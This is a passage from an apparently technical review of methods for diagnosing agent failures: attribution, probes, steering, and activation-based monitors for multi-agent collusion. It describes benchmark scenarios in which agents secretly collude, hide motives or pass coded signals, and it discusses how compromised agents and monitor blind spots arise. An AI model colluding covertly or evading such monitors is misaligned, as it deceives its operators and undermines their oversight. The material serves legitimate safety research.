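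Chen and colleagues suggest that the steps in between offer plausible competing explanations. Leave-one-out probably drops so steeply for a more specific reason. If a single agent handles the whole trip in one context, deleting the search result but leaving the note that the agent wrote from it will hardly change the probability of payment, because the agent can still read the note. Yet a different search result would have led to a different note. Leave-one-out measures the direct effect of a component and misses the effect that passes through later ones. The analyst must rerun the agent from the altered step to capture both.

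The results for chains of causes fit this account. For unsafe actions, Chen and colleagues also labelled the steps through which an attack spread and the later steps that carried out the harmful action. Leave-one-out placed 64% to 90% of the later steps among its top three, depending on the dataset, but only 21% to 29% of the earlier ones. The incremental method found more of the earlier steps in two datasets (47% and 63%) but none in the third.

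These labels are also uncertain, because language models helped produce and review them, and Chen and colleagues accept that some runs have other plausible explanations. Still, this test is much harder than the eight cases, and its results suggest that simple attribution is useful for causes close to an action but unreliable for distant ones.

Both methods also require the probability that the model assigns to a given action after the analyst alters the history. Many monitors lack access to these probabilities, and a company that rents its model may not get them.

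The assumption that runs are separate has been tested less. Zhu and colleagues argue that when a system serves many users at once, it becomes intractable to tell which request failed and whether a bad decision or a shortage of resources caused the failure. An operator can solve part of this problem by tagging every message and tool call with its request. Tags do not help much when runs affect one another, for example when one traveller's note is stored in memory that the agents consult for another.

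### Attribution against trace reading

Chaduvula and colleagues set out to compare older attribution methods with reading traces. They conclude that attribution works for static predictions but cannot reliably diagnose failed agent runs, which is a stronger claim than their experiments support.

The static task was to classify job advertisements as IT or not. The experimenters perturbed the inputs and measured how stable the ranking of important features was, using a rank correlation where 1 means an identical order. A logistic regression on word frequencies scored 0.86 and a small neural network scored 0.61. The paper's summary reports only the 0.86, which comes from a model whose weights can be read directly. A stable ranking is also not necessarily accurate, since a method that returned the same ranking for every input would score 1.

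For agents, they used 50 airline customer-service tasks from a benchmark called TAU-bench, with the model o4-mini, and 33 web research tasks from AssistantBench, with GPT-4.1. Another model, GPT-5, then read each trace and judged whether the run had violated any of six rubrics. For example, a run violates the state-tracking rubric if the agent loses track of the situation, such as which booking it is changing. The airline results were as follows:

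| Rubric | Violated in failed runs | Violated in successful runs | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | 63% | 42% | 0.473 |
| State tracking | 53% | 19% | 0.422 |
| Tool correctness | 32% | 45% | 0.415 |
| Tool choice | 26% | 29% | 0.122 |
| Error recovery | 68% | 68% | 0.115 |
| Plan adherence | 21% | 13% | 0.090 |

State-tracking errors were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs with such an error succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without one, a drop of 36 percentage points (49%). This correlation may not be causal. Failed runs may be longer, for instance, and give an agent more chances to lose track.

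The sample is also small, and the reported numbers are slightly inconsistent. The paper lists 28 successes and 22 failures, but its percentages fit 31 and 19, with state-tracking errors in 10 of the 19 failed runs and 6 of the 31 successful ones. With those counts, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time (Fisher's exact test), which is weak evidence because any of six rubrics could have shown such a difference. AssistantBench has too few successes to confirm the pattern, with only two in 33 runs. Only failed runs there violated the tool-choice rubric, but if violations were unrelated to failure, there would still be about a 29% chance that neither successful run had one.

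The judge, GPT-5, read each trace once without being told whether the run had succeeded. Withholding the outcome stops it from simply copying that outcome, although a trace can make a failure fairly obvious. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is subjective, but they report no repeated judgements or comparison with human labels.

The SHAP values in the table are the paper's only test of attribution on agents. Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each run to six yes-or-no scores, one per rubric, and trained a logistic regression to predict success from them. They then applied SHAP to that regression, so the values attribute its predictions to the rubric scores, not to the agents' inputs or actions. The scores don't record the order of events, so this method could not have found the step where a run went wrong. The SHAP values also don't show whether a violation is associated with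 success or failure. Tool correctness ranks third, but its violations were more common in successful runs.

The comparison is therefore unfair to attribution, which was given only six numbers that the trace reader had produced from the whole traces. Nobody measured how often the trace reader found the right step, so its claimed advantage in locating failures is untested. The results of Chen and colleagues are a better guide because they applied attribution to the components of the run and had a labelled cause to compare the output against.

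The Minimal Explanation Packet that Chaduvula and colleagues propose does not depend on the comparison. It combines an explanation, the evidence and context behind it, and some indication of whether to trust it. For a classifier, these could be a list of SHAP scores, the text with its predicted label, and a measure of how stable the scores are. For an agent, the explanation links the agent's reasoning to its actions, the evidence comes from the trace, and rubric results and replays of the run indicate whether to trust the explanation.

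In the trip example, the packet might include a statement that the researcher dropped the arrival date at step 3, along with the search result and the note. To check this, one would restore the date, rerun the verifier and see whether it rejects the plan. This replay would test the cause directly, which neither a rubric nor a SHAP value does. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend replays but report none, so their experiments do not test the most valuable part of the packet.

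## Circuits, features and probes inside a single agent

Attribution methods score a model's inputs. An analyst who can also see inside the model might learn more, such as why the trip team's researcher left the arrival date out of its note when the search result contained it. But the best-known successes of circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and probes come from short, fixed prompts. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) describe four assumptions behind those successes that can fail when an agent runs, and test them on a web-browsing agent.

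### What the methods assume

Circuit analysis depends on localizability, the assumption that a few components and input positions account for a behaviour, and that they are the same across examples. Grammar is an easy case. A model writes "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" and "is" after "The key to the cabinet". The prompts differ in one word, so the analyst can start there and trace that word's effect through the network. A web agent's prompt is harder to analyse because it contains a task, a summary of the page, a list of possible actions and a history of earlier steps, and any combination of these may matter.

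Circuit analysis also depends on stationarity, meaning a fixed baseline for comparison. Activation patching is informative only if the original run and the altered copy differ in one controlled respect. But an agent's prompt changes at every step, because each action lengthens the history and may load a new page.

Probes and sparse autoencoders need training data that resemble the data they will be applied to. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text learns directions for concepts common in text, and may have none for tracking a goal or choosing a tool.

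Finally, most of these methods look for a decision in the activations at one position in one step. But an agent might settle on a plan gradually, in which case no single set of activations would contain the whole decision.

### A web agent that invents page elements

Aghzal and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on live websites with tasks from the Online-Mind2Web benchmark. At each step, they prompted the model with a list of the actions available on the page and told it to choose one. Any action not on the list counted as a hallucination. For example, when the task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's site, the model tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, when it could have clicked "Shop". The agent took 2,071 actions in 300 episodes, and 32.6% of them were hallucinations.

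The logit lens gives a first look at these errors by converting an intermediate layer's activations into the words the model would favour if it stopped there. In hallucinated cases, layers 21 to 27 converged on words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore". The Chinese word for "search" often appeared at layer 24 before the English one. This suggests that the model was relying on a general idea of what a website offers rather than on the list it was given.

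The experimenters next looked for the components responsible. Each of the model's 28 layers has attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes the information at one position. Starting from valid actions, the experimenters disturbed one component at a time, either by amplifying a feed-forward network tenfold or by adding noise to a head. Most of these changes had little effect, but some produced invalid actions unlike the model's natural hallucinations. Amplifying layer 15, for example, turned one valid element name into a string that began "VA R-1000000000", whereas a natural hallucination reads like "Search make, model, or keyword". An error caused by disturbing a component therefore may not show whether that component contributes to natural errors.

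They also scaled groups of components together, a method that had reduced hallucinations in models that answer questions from retrieved documents. The best of more than 40 combinations tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of the feed-forward networks in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of hallucinations and broke 2.4% of valid actions. These percentages are consistent with fixing 47 of 528 hallucinations and breaking 14 of 591 valid actions, which would have reduced the total number of errors only from 528 to 495. Another combination, which amplified all the heads in layers 22 and 27, fixed 5.9% of hallucinations and broke 27.6% of valid actions.

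This is good evidence that no small set of heads and layers can be scaled to control how much the model hallucinates. It is weaker evidence that no hallucination circuit exists, because scaling a whole head changes everything that head does, and a circuit could run through particular directions within several heads.

The experimenters only partly succeeded in finding the responsible part of the prompt. When the model had begun an element's name with "Search", they corrupted one part of the prompt with noise and recorded the probability of that word. Noise in the action list lowered the probability to 0.33, while noise in the task description, or in the text just before the element's name, left it at 0.67 or 0.68. They then restored the original activations one layer and position at a time, and layer 27 gave the largest recovery, 0.36. That recovery is probably less informative than it looks,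 because layer 27 is the last layer, and restoring its full output at the point where the model picks the next word almost amounts to restoring the answer.

The experiment shows that the action list matters, but not which of its properties do. In a classic patching study of factual recall, replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" changes the model's answer from Paris to Rome, but there is no obvious equivalent swap for a list of links and buttons. The relevant part of the prompt also varied between examples. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element earlier in the run, so it could recover the name from its history when noise hid the list.

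### Patching when two runs diverge

Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matched pairs of runs for patching. They took first steps where the agent had chosen a valid action, removed that action from the list, and ran the agent again. The agent hallucinated in only 38% of cases and otherwise chose another valid action.

An agent that originally clicked "Shop" might click "Sell" when the "Shop" option is removed. At the first step, the two prompts differ only in that list entry, so if the analyst copies an activation from one run into the other, any change in the output comes from that entry. But the two clicks load different pages, so the prompts at the second step have different page summaries, action lists and histories. Position 500 may hold part of a car listing in one prompt and part of a valuation form in the other. Copying an activation between these prompts carries over the page,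 the options and the history together, so the analyst can no longer trace a change in the output to the missing entry.

By the second step, the original and altered runs chose the same element in only 28% of pairs. The similarity of their pages, measured as the share of distinct words found on both, had fallen from 1 to 0.52.

The obstacle applies to comparisons across steps. An analyst can still hold the record fixed up to a given step and patch within that step, as in the earlier example of the researcher's note. Matched pairs for this could come from the 38% of cases where removing the action did produce a hallucination, though that would leave out the other pages. Such a patch would help explain one action but not its consequences. To study the consequences, the analyst would have to let many patched and unpatched runs continue and compare how often they fail. This is harder on live websites,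 because the pages may change between runs.

### Prediction, correction and explanation

Probes did much better than the search for components. Aghzal and colleagues trained them on 1,433 actions to tell hallucinated actions from valid ones, and tested them on 356 actions from other episodes. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.80.

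They conclude that the model is already committed to the hallucination at that point, before the error appears. But a probe could also predict the error just by detecting the kind of page the agent is on. For example, an agent that tends to search will often invent a search box if the site doesn't have one. Identical prompts also produce identical activations at their last token, so a probe there can only estimate how likely the prompt is to lead to an error. It cannot tell whether the model has already committed to the error or is only in circumstances that make it likely.

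A probe's direction can also serve as a tool for correction. In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to:

h′ = h + αv̂, with v̂ = −(w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖

Here w is the vector of probe weights, σ contains each coordinate's standard deviation in the training data, and α is the steering strength. The minus sign makes v̂ point towards valid actions. Steering worked best in layer 17, at the point where the model starts to specify the page element. The experimenters then applied the same direction to prompts that listed the actions by number instead of in JSON, a structured data format.

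| Strength α | Original format: errors fixed | Original format: valid actions broken | Numbered list: errors fixed | Numbered list: valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 41.9% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 58.1% | 7.0% |

More strength did not help. In the original format, α = 80 fixed nothing and broke 96.9% of valid actions.

The best result is consistent with fixing 35 of 41 errors and breaking 9 of 129 valid actions, which would cut the number of errors from 41 to 15. With so few cases, the true share of errors fixed could plausibly be from 72% to 93%. The strength and layer also appear to have been the best of several tried on the same cases, which would inflate the result. An action counts as "fixed" if it exists on the page, so it may still be the wrong one for the task.

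The 0.80 and the 85% come from different moments in the model's output. Steering at the end of the prompt, where the early warning is available, fixed at most 41.5% of errors and broke 10.8% of valid actions. To get the better correction, an operator would have to wait until the model had started to write its action.

Steering shows that pushing the activations along this direction changes the action, but even a perfect correction would not show how the model arrived at its original activations, which list entries contributed, or which components were responsible. The drop from 85% to 58% with the numbered list suggests that the direction partly represents the format of the prompt. Still, 58% is far more than any combination of components achieved, so some of what the direction captures does carry over. Training the probe on several formats might preserve more of the effect.

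The sparse autoencoder provided no explanation either. The experimenters used one that others had trained for this model. Its dictionary has 131,072 directions, of which 64 are active for a typical token. They picked the ten directions whose activity differed most between hallucinated and valid cases and looked at which words each one promoted. Most of the words had nothing to do with the errors. However, they tested only layer 27, where activations mostly concern the next word. A middle layer would have been a fairer choice, since the best probes were in layers 17 and 18.

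Sparse autoencoders have done better on OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) reports that the autoencoder's features preserved most of the information about a run's outcome that the raw activations contained. This supports using the features for prediction, though a feature can predict failure even if no one can say what it means.

All of the web-agent results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one kind of failure, made-up page elements. This failure is unusually easy to study because software can check each action against a list. The researcher's missing arrival date would be harder to study, since an analyst would first have to decide which details belonged in the note. Aghzal and colleagues argue that robots, coding agents and other tool users present the same difficulties, but they support this with published descriptions of failures,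 not further experiments.

### Labelling success and failure at each step

In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) label each step separately to study when failures occur. They trained another 7-billion-parameter model, Llama-2-7B, to act in two text-based simulations. In ScienceWorld the agent carries out school-level experiments, and in AlfWorld it does household chores.

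The final reward for a run does not show which steps helped. To score step t, the experimenters therefore let the agent continue from that step N times and averaged the final rewards:

r_t = (1/N) Σ r(τ_t, e⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here τ_t is the run up to step t and e⁽ⁱ⁾ is one sampled continuation. They then turned the score into a label with conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new case with a calibration set of known cases. Given n successful calibration steps, they calculated

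p_s = (number of those steps with a reward of r_t or lower + 1) / (n + 1)

A small p_s means r_t would be unusually low for a successful step. The corresponding value for failing steps, p_f, counts those with a reward of r_t or higher. A step is labeled a success if p_s is at least 0.1 and p_f is below 0.1, and a failure if the reverse holds. Otherwise it gets no label.

For example, suppose a step has a reward of 0.3, and the calibration sets contain 99 successful and 99 failing steps. If 4 of the successful steps scored 0.3 or lower, p_s is 5/100 = 0.05. If 40 of the failing steps scored 0.3 or higher, p_f is 41/100 = 0.41. The step is labelled a failure because only p_s is below 0.1. If both values were above 0.1, the score would be ambiguous and the step would be left unlabelled.

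The method guarantees that a successful step has at most a 10% chance of being labeled a failure, and a failing step at most a 10% chance of being labeled a success. This holds only if new steps come from the same distribution as the calibration steps, a condition that is hard to meet when an agent's surroundings change. The guarantee also depends on how the calibration steps were sorted into successes and failures. It covers only the labels, so a probe trained on them can be wrong much more often.

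Kaur and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each layer and step. They report accuracies for steps 2 to 10 in four of the 32 layers:

| Test | Range of accuracy |
|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, familiar kinds of task | 83% to 100% |
| ScienceWorld, new kinds of task | 50% to 100% |
| AlfWorld | 60% to 95% |

They suggest that ScienceWorld gave better results because it rewards partial progress, while AlfWorld rewards only a finished task.

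These figures probably rest on few examples. The ScienceWorld test sets contained 360 familiar and 165 new tasks, but percentages such as 83%, 91% and 92% suggest that each probe was tested on only 11 or 12 labelled steps. The AlfWorld accuracies are all multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 steps per probe. A probe that gets 12 out of 12 steps right could still have a true accuracy of about 78%.

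Kaur and colleagues also got only a modest gain from steering the agent, and they call these results preliminary. Steering it once towards the "success" direction, at step 3, improved accuracy in ScienceWorld by 1.1%. Methods that need more compute gained between 2.8% (generating several attempts and keeping the best) and 6.8% (further training on pairs of better and worse runs).

With a label for each step instead of one for the whole run, researchers can ask when a run starts to go wrong. But separate probes do not explain how a decision forms over several steps, for example how the information at step 3 developed into the information at step 7.

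### Probes in longer runs

The most favourable evidence for probes in long runs comes from coding agents. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), Silva, Tu and Monperrus recorded 22,714 runs by two open models on 1,231 programming tasks, with a median length of 52 steps. They tested the program after every edit and trained probes to read from the model's activations whether the current code parsed, whether it passed all its tests, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, and whether it had broken a test that used to pass.

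The probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 when predicting whether code passed all its tests. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at 0.50, so the classifiers were not simply fitting noise. The signal was strongest in the middle layers, and probes trained on one benchmark also worked on the other. The activations also predicted the program's state up to about 25 steps ahead at better than chance. This suggests that a changing prompt and a long history do not by themselves prevent a probe from working.

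A probe could appear to predict 25 steps ahead just by reading the program's current state. The median run contained only two edits, and a program keeps its label until the next edit, so in many cases the program may be unchanged 25 steps later.

A greater concern is that some tasks are harder than others, so a predictor can score well from task difficulty alone. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempts two tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each attempt by its task's failure rate reaches an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts, without using any information about what happened in them. Within either task, every attempt gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

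For a set of repeated attempts by one model, the overall AUROC splits into two parts:

A_pool = w·A_within + (1 − w)·A_cross

A_within compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, A_cross compares failed and successful attempts at different tasks, and w is the share of comparisons that are within a task. In the runs by Laguna-XS.2, one of the models that Silva and colleagues studied, w was about 0.0007, so the overall figure comes almost entirely from comparisons between different tasks.

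Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on activations after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns to predict an attempt's final outcome, using the part of Silva and colleagues' collection with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks. Among attempts at the same task, the mean AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The Laguna sample was large enough to rule out values of about 0.55 or more, but not a weak signal. The activations did contain plenty of other information. For example, they identified the code repository almost perfectly, which may help a probe recognise hard tasks.

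This does not refute Silva and colleagues, who asked about the state of the code throughout a run, including after the agent had seen test results. But they split their data by task, which prevents a probe from memorising individual tasks but still allows it to recognise difficult ones. Shuffling the labels does not remove that advantage either. Activations could reflect the state of the code quite well late in a run but reveal little early on about whether one attempt will go better than another at the same task. The same question applies to the probes for web hallucinations and for successful steps, because their test scores also mix different pages or tasks.

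The null result is limited because it comes from linear probes. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes a case in which a model's long reasoning made a signal harder for linear probes to detect. Using GPT-OSS-20B's activations from before it answered, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network reached 0.76, though the neural network did not do better in every test.

What an operator needs from a probe depends on the decision. A warning that a task is hard can help when choosing a stronger model or asking for human help, but stopping a run that is under way requires stronger evidence. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded Laguna runs under a fixed computing budget, stopping runs after five turns increased the number of solved tasks only once the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. In the OpenVLA experiments, waiting longer generally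 gave more accurate predictions but left less chance of rescuing the run.

The task may be harder with stronger models. In a separate set of runs by 17 models, predictors based on visible behaviour reached a within-task AUROC of 0.83 for the weakest model, but only 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Those predictors did not use activations, and the models differed in more than strength. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a probe that works on a 7-billion-parameter web agent will also work on a much more capable one.

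Some questions about agents do allow a controlled comparison. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) passed recorded agent runs through a separate language model and read that model's activations. Some pairs of runs had identical messages and the same final action, and differed only in information missing from the description of the tool that the agent called. The guard models they tested, which are language models trained to label content safe or unsafe, did no better than chance on these pairs. Yet a direction in the guards' own activations ranked the unsafe run higher in up to 94% of pairs. When the experimenters altered the description of a tool that the agent never called, the direction's ranking was close to chance.

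Such pairs are possible because nobody reruns the agent, so the two records cannot diverge. The method also works without access to the agent's internals, so a company that rents its model but keeps full records can use it. However, the probe measures how another model represents the run, so it cannot explain what happened inside the agent.

Unfamiliar data remained a problem. Jiao and Anderson tested a linear probe on six collections of agent runs and scored it with macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of cases a detector finds with the share of its detections that are right, and macro-F1 averages this score over the safe and unsafe classes. With training examples from all six collections, the probe averaged 80.7, against 62.3 for the best guard model. When they left each collection out of training in turn, the probe averaged 62.6 on the excluded collection, against 61.1 for the best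 guard model. On one collection, TraceSafe, the probe's score fell from 77.5 to 41.7. An operator who wants the higher scores will probably need labelled runs from its own agents, and new ones whenever the tools or prompts change.

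## Reading the activations of several agents together

A probe on one agent can miss group-level properties such as collusion, which belong to a set of agents and not to any one of them. Suppose two of the four analysts on an investment committee secretly own shares in the same company. One praises the company, and the other raises doubts about the alternatives. Each argument is defensible, so someone reading the messages one at a time will find nothing wrong, but together the arguments push the committee towards investing in that company.

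Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) devised the investment committee as one of the tests in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. By their definition, two or more agents collude if they have communicated, directly or through others, and each then takes an action that the system's operator considers harmful. A stricter version also requires that the communication caused the action. They dropped this condition because checking it means rerunning the agents without the messages, which a monitor often cannot do. As a result, two agents that talk and then make the same harmful mistake may count as colluders.

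### One decision from many scores

The simplest way to monitor a group is to apply the same kind of probe to every agent. The probe gives agent i a score sᵢ = zᵢ · d, where zᵢ is the agent's standardised activation vector and d is the direction that best separated colluders from honest agents during training. The monitor must then turn the scores into a single decision about the group.

This would be easy if the monitor had one group G of suspects. It could compare how probable the scores are if G colludes with how probable they are if nobody does, and raise an alarm when the ratio is high. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate has higher recall. But a monitor seldom knows whom to suspect. Five agents can form 2⁵ − 5 − 1 = 26 groups of two or more, and each group implies a different distribution of scores. "Somebody is colluding" is therefore a composite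 hypothesis, one that covers many possible distributions. The generalised likelihood ratio handles this by using the group that fits the scores best:

Λ(s) = max_G p_G(s) / p₀(s)

Here p_G is the probability density of the scores if G colludes, and p₀ is the density if nobody does. If the signal's strength is unknown, the test maximises over that too. The largest of 26 ratios will sometimes be high by chance, so the alarm needs a higher threshold than it would for a single suspected group.

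For example, suppose honest agents' scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and colluders' scores have mean 3. Five agents, two of them colluding, score 0.4, 2.6, −0.3, 2.3 and 0.1. With a 1% limit on false alarms, an alarm based on the highest score goes off at 2.88 or above, and an alarm based on the mean goes off at 1.04 or above. The highest score here is 2.6 and the mean is 1.02, so neither alarm goes off.

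The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a group G is the sum of 3sᵢ − 4.5 over its members. Only agents that score above 1.5 increase it, so the best-fitting group is the second and fourth agents, with a total of 3.3 + 2.4 = 5.7. If any collusion is known to involve exactly two agents, the test simply adds the two highest scores, which gives 4.9. A threshold of 4.37 keeps false alarms at or below 1% across the ten possible pairs, so this alarm does go off.

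Over many such episodes, a monitor that uses the highest score catches 80% of colluding pairs, one that uses the mean catches 64%, and one that uses the sum of the two highest scores catches at least 87%. A monitor given the identities of the two suspects would catch 97%, at most ten percentage points more than the sum catches without that information.

The mean does better when the same total signal is spread over more agents:

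| Recall at 1% false alarms | Two colluders, scores raised by 3 | Four colluders, scores raised by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 80% | 30% |
| Mean score | 64% | 64% |

Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every group size and signal strength, and they doubt that one exists, so they compare five methods. One takes the highest score. Another, for groups of four with two suspected colluders, subtracts the mean of the two lowest scores from the mean of the two highest, which cancels anything that raises every agent's score, such as an unfamiliar topic. Both are generalised likelihood ratio tests if the scores are independent and normally distributed, which is unlikely for agents that read one another's messages.

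A third method, alignment, averages the cosine similarity between the activation vectors of every pair of agents, without using the probe. The remaining two methods train a further classifier on whole groups, one using summary statistics of the scores and the other using the agents' activations, sorted by score.

A monitor that checks after every round also has to stop false alarms from accumulating. HELIOS, Rose and colleagues' framework for group-level detection, does this by multiplying the evidence from successive rounds. In the simplest case, the evidence is a likelihood ratio, which has an expected value of 1 in each round if nobody colludes. Ville's inequality then guarantees at most a 1% chance that the running product ever reaches 100, however long the conversation lasts. Taking the maximum over groups breaks this guarantee, because the largest of many ratios has an expected value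 above 1. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested the sequential version of HELIOS.

### NARCBench

The experimenters tested the five methods on single decisions, using a benchmark called NARCBench. Its training scenarios are 50 committee decisions in 17 domains, such as medicine, hiring and auditing. In one, four agents on a hospital committee must decide which of two patients gets a liver. Two of the agents learn that a major financial donor favours the patient with the weaker medical case, and they are told to secure the liver for that patient without mentioning the donor. These two plan in a private channel, then all four agents debate for three rounds and each gives a recommendation. In the control version, no agent receives such an instruction. The experimenters kept a collusion run only if both colluders voted as instructed and their messages showed coordination, which left 36 of the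 50 scenarios.

They then applied the trained probes, unchanged, to two other sets of tasks. One has six types of scenario with different structures, including the investment committee, a newsroom and a code review in which the submitter has planted a security flaw. The other is blackjack, where one player counts cards and passes the count to a partner through ordinary table talk, using a code they agreed on in private.

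Language models, including strong Claude models, could not tell collusion from honest play in the blackjack transcripts without examples of this kind of code. Claude Sonnet caught 11 of the 20 collusion runs when given examples from the committee scenarios instead.

The table shows the AUROC of three of the activation methods for the four open-weight models.

| Model | Six scenario types: highest score | Six scenario types: top two minus rest | Six scenario types: alignment | Blackjack: highest score | Blackjack: top two minus rest | Blackjack: alignment |
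|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-OSS-20B produced usable collusion runs in only three of the six scenario types. In the other three, it refused to collude or its runs failed the experimenters' checks.

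In blackjack, the best method for each model reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. But the best method differed between models, and the experimenters identified it from these same results. Each of the five methods scored 0.77 or lower on at least one model, so an operator who had to choose a method in advance could not count on 0.99.

Blackjack was the hardest task for text-based monitors, but the probes did worse on the six scenario types. On those scenarios with Llama-3.1-70B, subtracting the lower scores from the higher ones gave an AUROC of 0.92 but caught only 38% of collusion runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. For Qwen3-32B, the best AUROC on the same scenarios fell from 0.88 when two of four agents colluded to 0.64 when two of eight did.

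The benchmark is also too small to measure low false-alarm rates. Alignment separated Llama's blackjack runs perfectly, but with only 20 control runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%.

These results offer only mixed support for reading agents together. The highest score, which depends on a single agent, did better than the top-two comparison on every model in blackjack. On the six scenario types, the comparison helped with three models and hurt with DeepSeek. The strongest evidence for a group-level method comes from GPT-OSS-20B in blackjack, where alignment reached 0.99 and no other method exceeded 0.77.

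### Collusion that nobody asked for

Rose and colleagues also tested the probes on agents that had not been told to collude, in a set-up from Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026). Two agents check each other's work for ten rounds, but a bug in the character count keeps them from sending enough information for a proper check. Sometimes they accept each other's work anyway. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something the experimenters counted as collusion.

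The probes transferred only partly. The classifier trained on sorted activations reached an AUROC of 0.73, and alignment reached 0.64. The three methods that use only the probe scores performed at chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.51.

Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' justifications and reflections and found reasoning about collusion in only 2 of the 229 collusive rounds. If the agents colluded deliberately, someone reading those passages would have missed nearly all of it. But Rose and colleagues do not know whether the agents colluded deliberately or judged badly, and an agent that carelessly approves work it could not check has no plan to write down.

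### Distance from normal behaviour

NARCBench's probes need examples of colluders. AcMAS, a detector presented by Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, looks instead for agents whose activations are unusual. The monitor scales activation vectors from normal runs to length 1 and averages them into a prototype μ. It then measures how far the direction of a new activation vector h is from the prototype:

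δ = 1 − cos(h, μ)

It flags the agent if δ exceeds a threshold, which was 0.12 in the experiments. About 50 normal runs are enough to build the prototype, but setting the threshold requires some examples of attacks.

Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS on agents compromised by deceptive prompts, misleading tool results or false memories. With GPT-OSS-20B, it caught 92% to 95% of compromised agents, with false-alarm rates of 4% to 7% and an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. G-Safeguard, a detector that models the messages between agents as a network, had F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.74 when all agents acted in fixed rounds, but only 0.41 to 0.46 when each worked at its own pace. AcMAS had F1 scores of at least 0.92 in both conditions because it does not depend on the order of messages.

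Xu and colleagues observe that compromised agents have similar activations, since a message from one influences the next, but AcMAS compares each agent with the prototype separately, so it is not really a group-level detector. They did not test it on agents that conspire. Its false alarms would add up across the agents in a large team, as they do across the steps of a long run.

AcMAS can also try to repair an agent by moving its activations towards the prototype and generating the response again. In the tests, this reduced the success rate of attacks from 85–91% to 2–5%. At least 96% of tasks still produced a final output, correct or not, compared with 68–90% for G-Safeguard, which isolates suspected agents.

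### Instructions and decisions

In both NARCBench and the AcMAS tests, every bad agent had received a malicious instruction or other malicious content, and no good agent had. A detector could therefore score well just by recognising that material, whether or not the agent acted on it. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested whether detectors do this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*

Mohsin and Rahman reused NARCBench's 50 committee scenarios with another model, Qwen3-14B, and groups of three to eight agents. They also added agents that resemble colluders in some way. The most important are refusers, which receive the same instruction and private invitation as colluders, plus a note that they have decided not to take part. Other agents coordinate in private for an honest purpose, or openly favour the option that colluders would push. The benchmark has 2,500 committee episodes and 1,476 code-review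 episodes. They tested each probe only on scenarios and instruction wordings that were not in its training data.

A probe trained on these data with NARCBench's recipe could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46, about chance). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS's detector, because Xu and colleagues had not released their code. The rebuilt detector flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of ordinary agents. Flagging refusers is less of a problem for AcMAS, which is meant to find agents under attack. An operator might want to know that an agent has received a malicious instruction even if the agent refuses it.

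The obvious remedy is to include refusers among the good agents in training. Mohsin and Rahman did this, and their probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00. It also caught 86% of all collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. But a refuser's prompt contains a note that a colluder's does not, so the probe might only be responding to the instruction and the note's absence.

To find out, they ran the same public messages through the model again without the instruction, the note or the private messages. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In the code-review task and with two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. Part of this drop may have occurred because the probe had never been trained on colluders' messages without the instruction. But in another test, the probe flagged 59% of the runs in which colluders received the instruction but neither made a private deal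 nor voted for the target. Most, but not all, of the probe's signal therefore appears to come from the instruction.

Neither team of developers appears to have published a reply. Rose and colleagues took precautions against probes that only recognise the wording of a prompt. For example, they trained a second probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. But none of those agents had been told to collude, so this check cannot show whether the main probe detects that instruction. A better test would have been the 14 committee scenarios they discarded because the colluders had not clearly followed through. They attribute their probes' signal to each agent's understanding of its role, which is close to Mohsin and Rahman's conclusion.

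### Votes and public arguments

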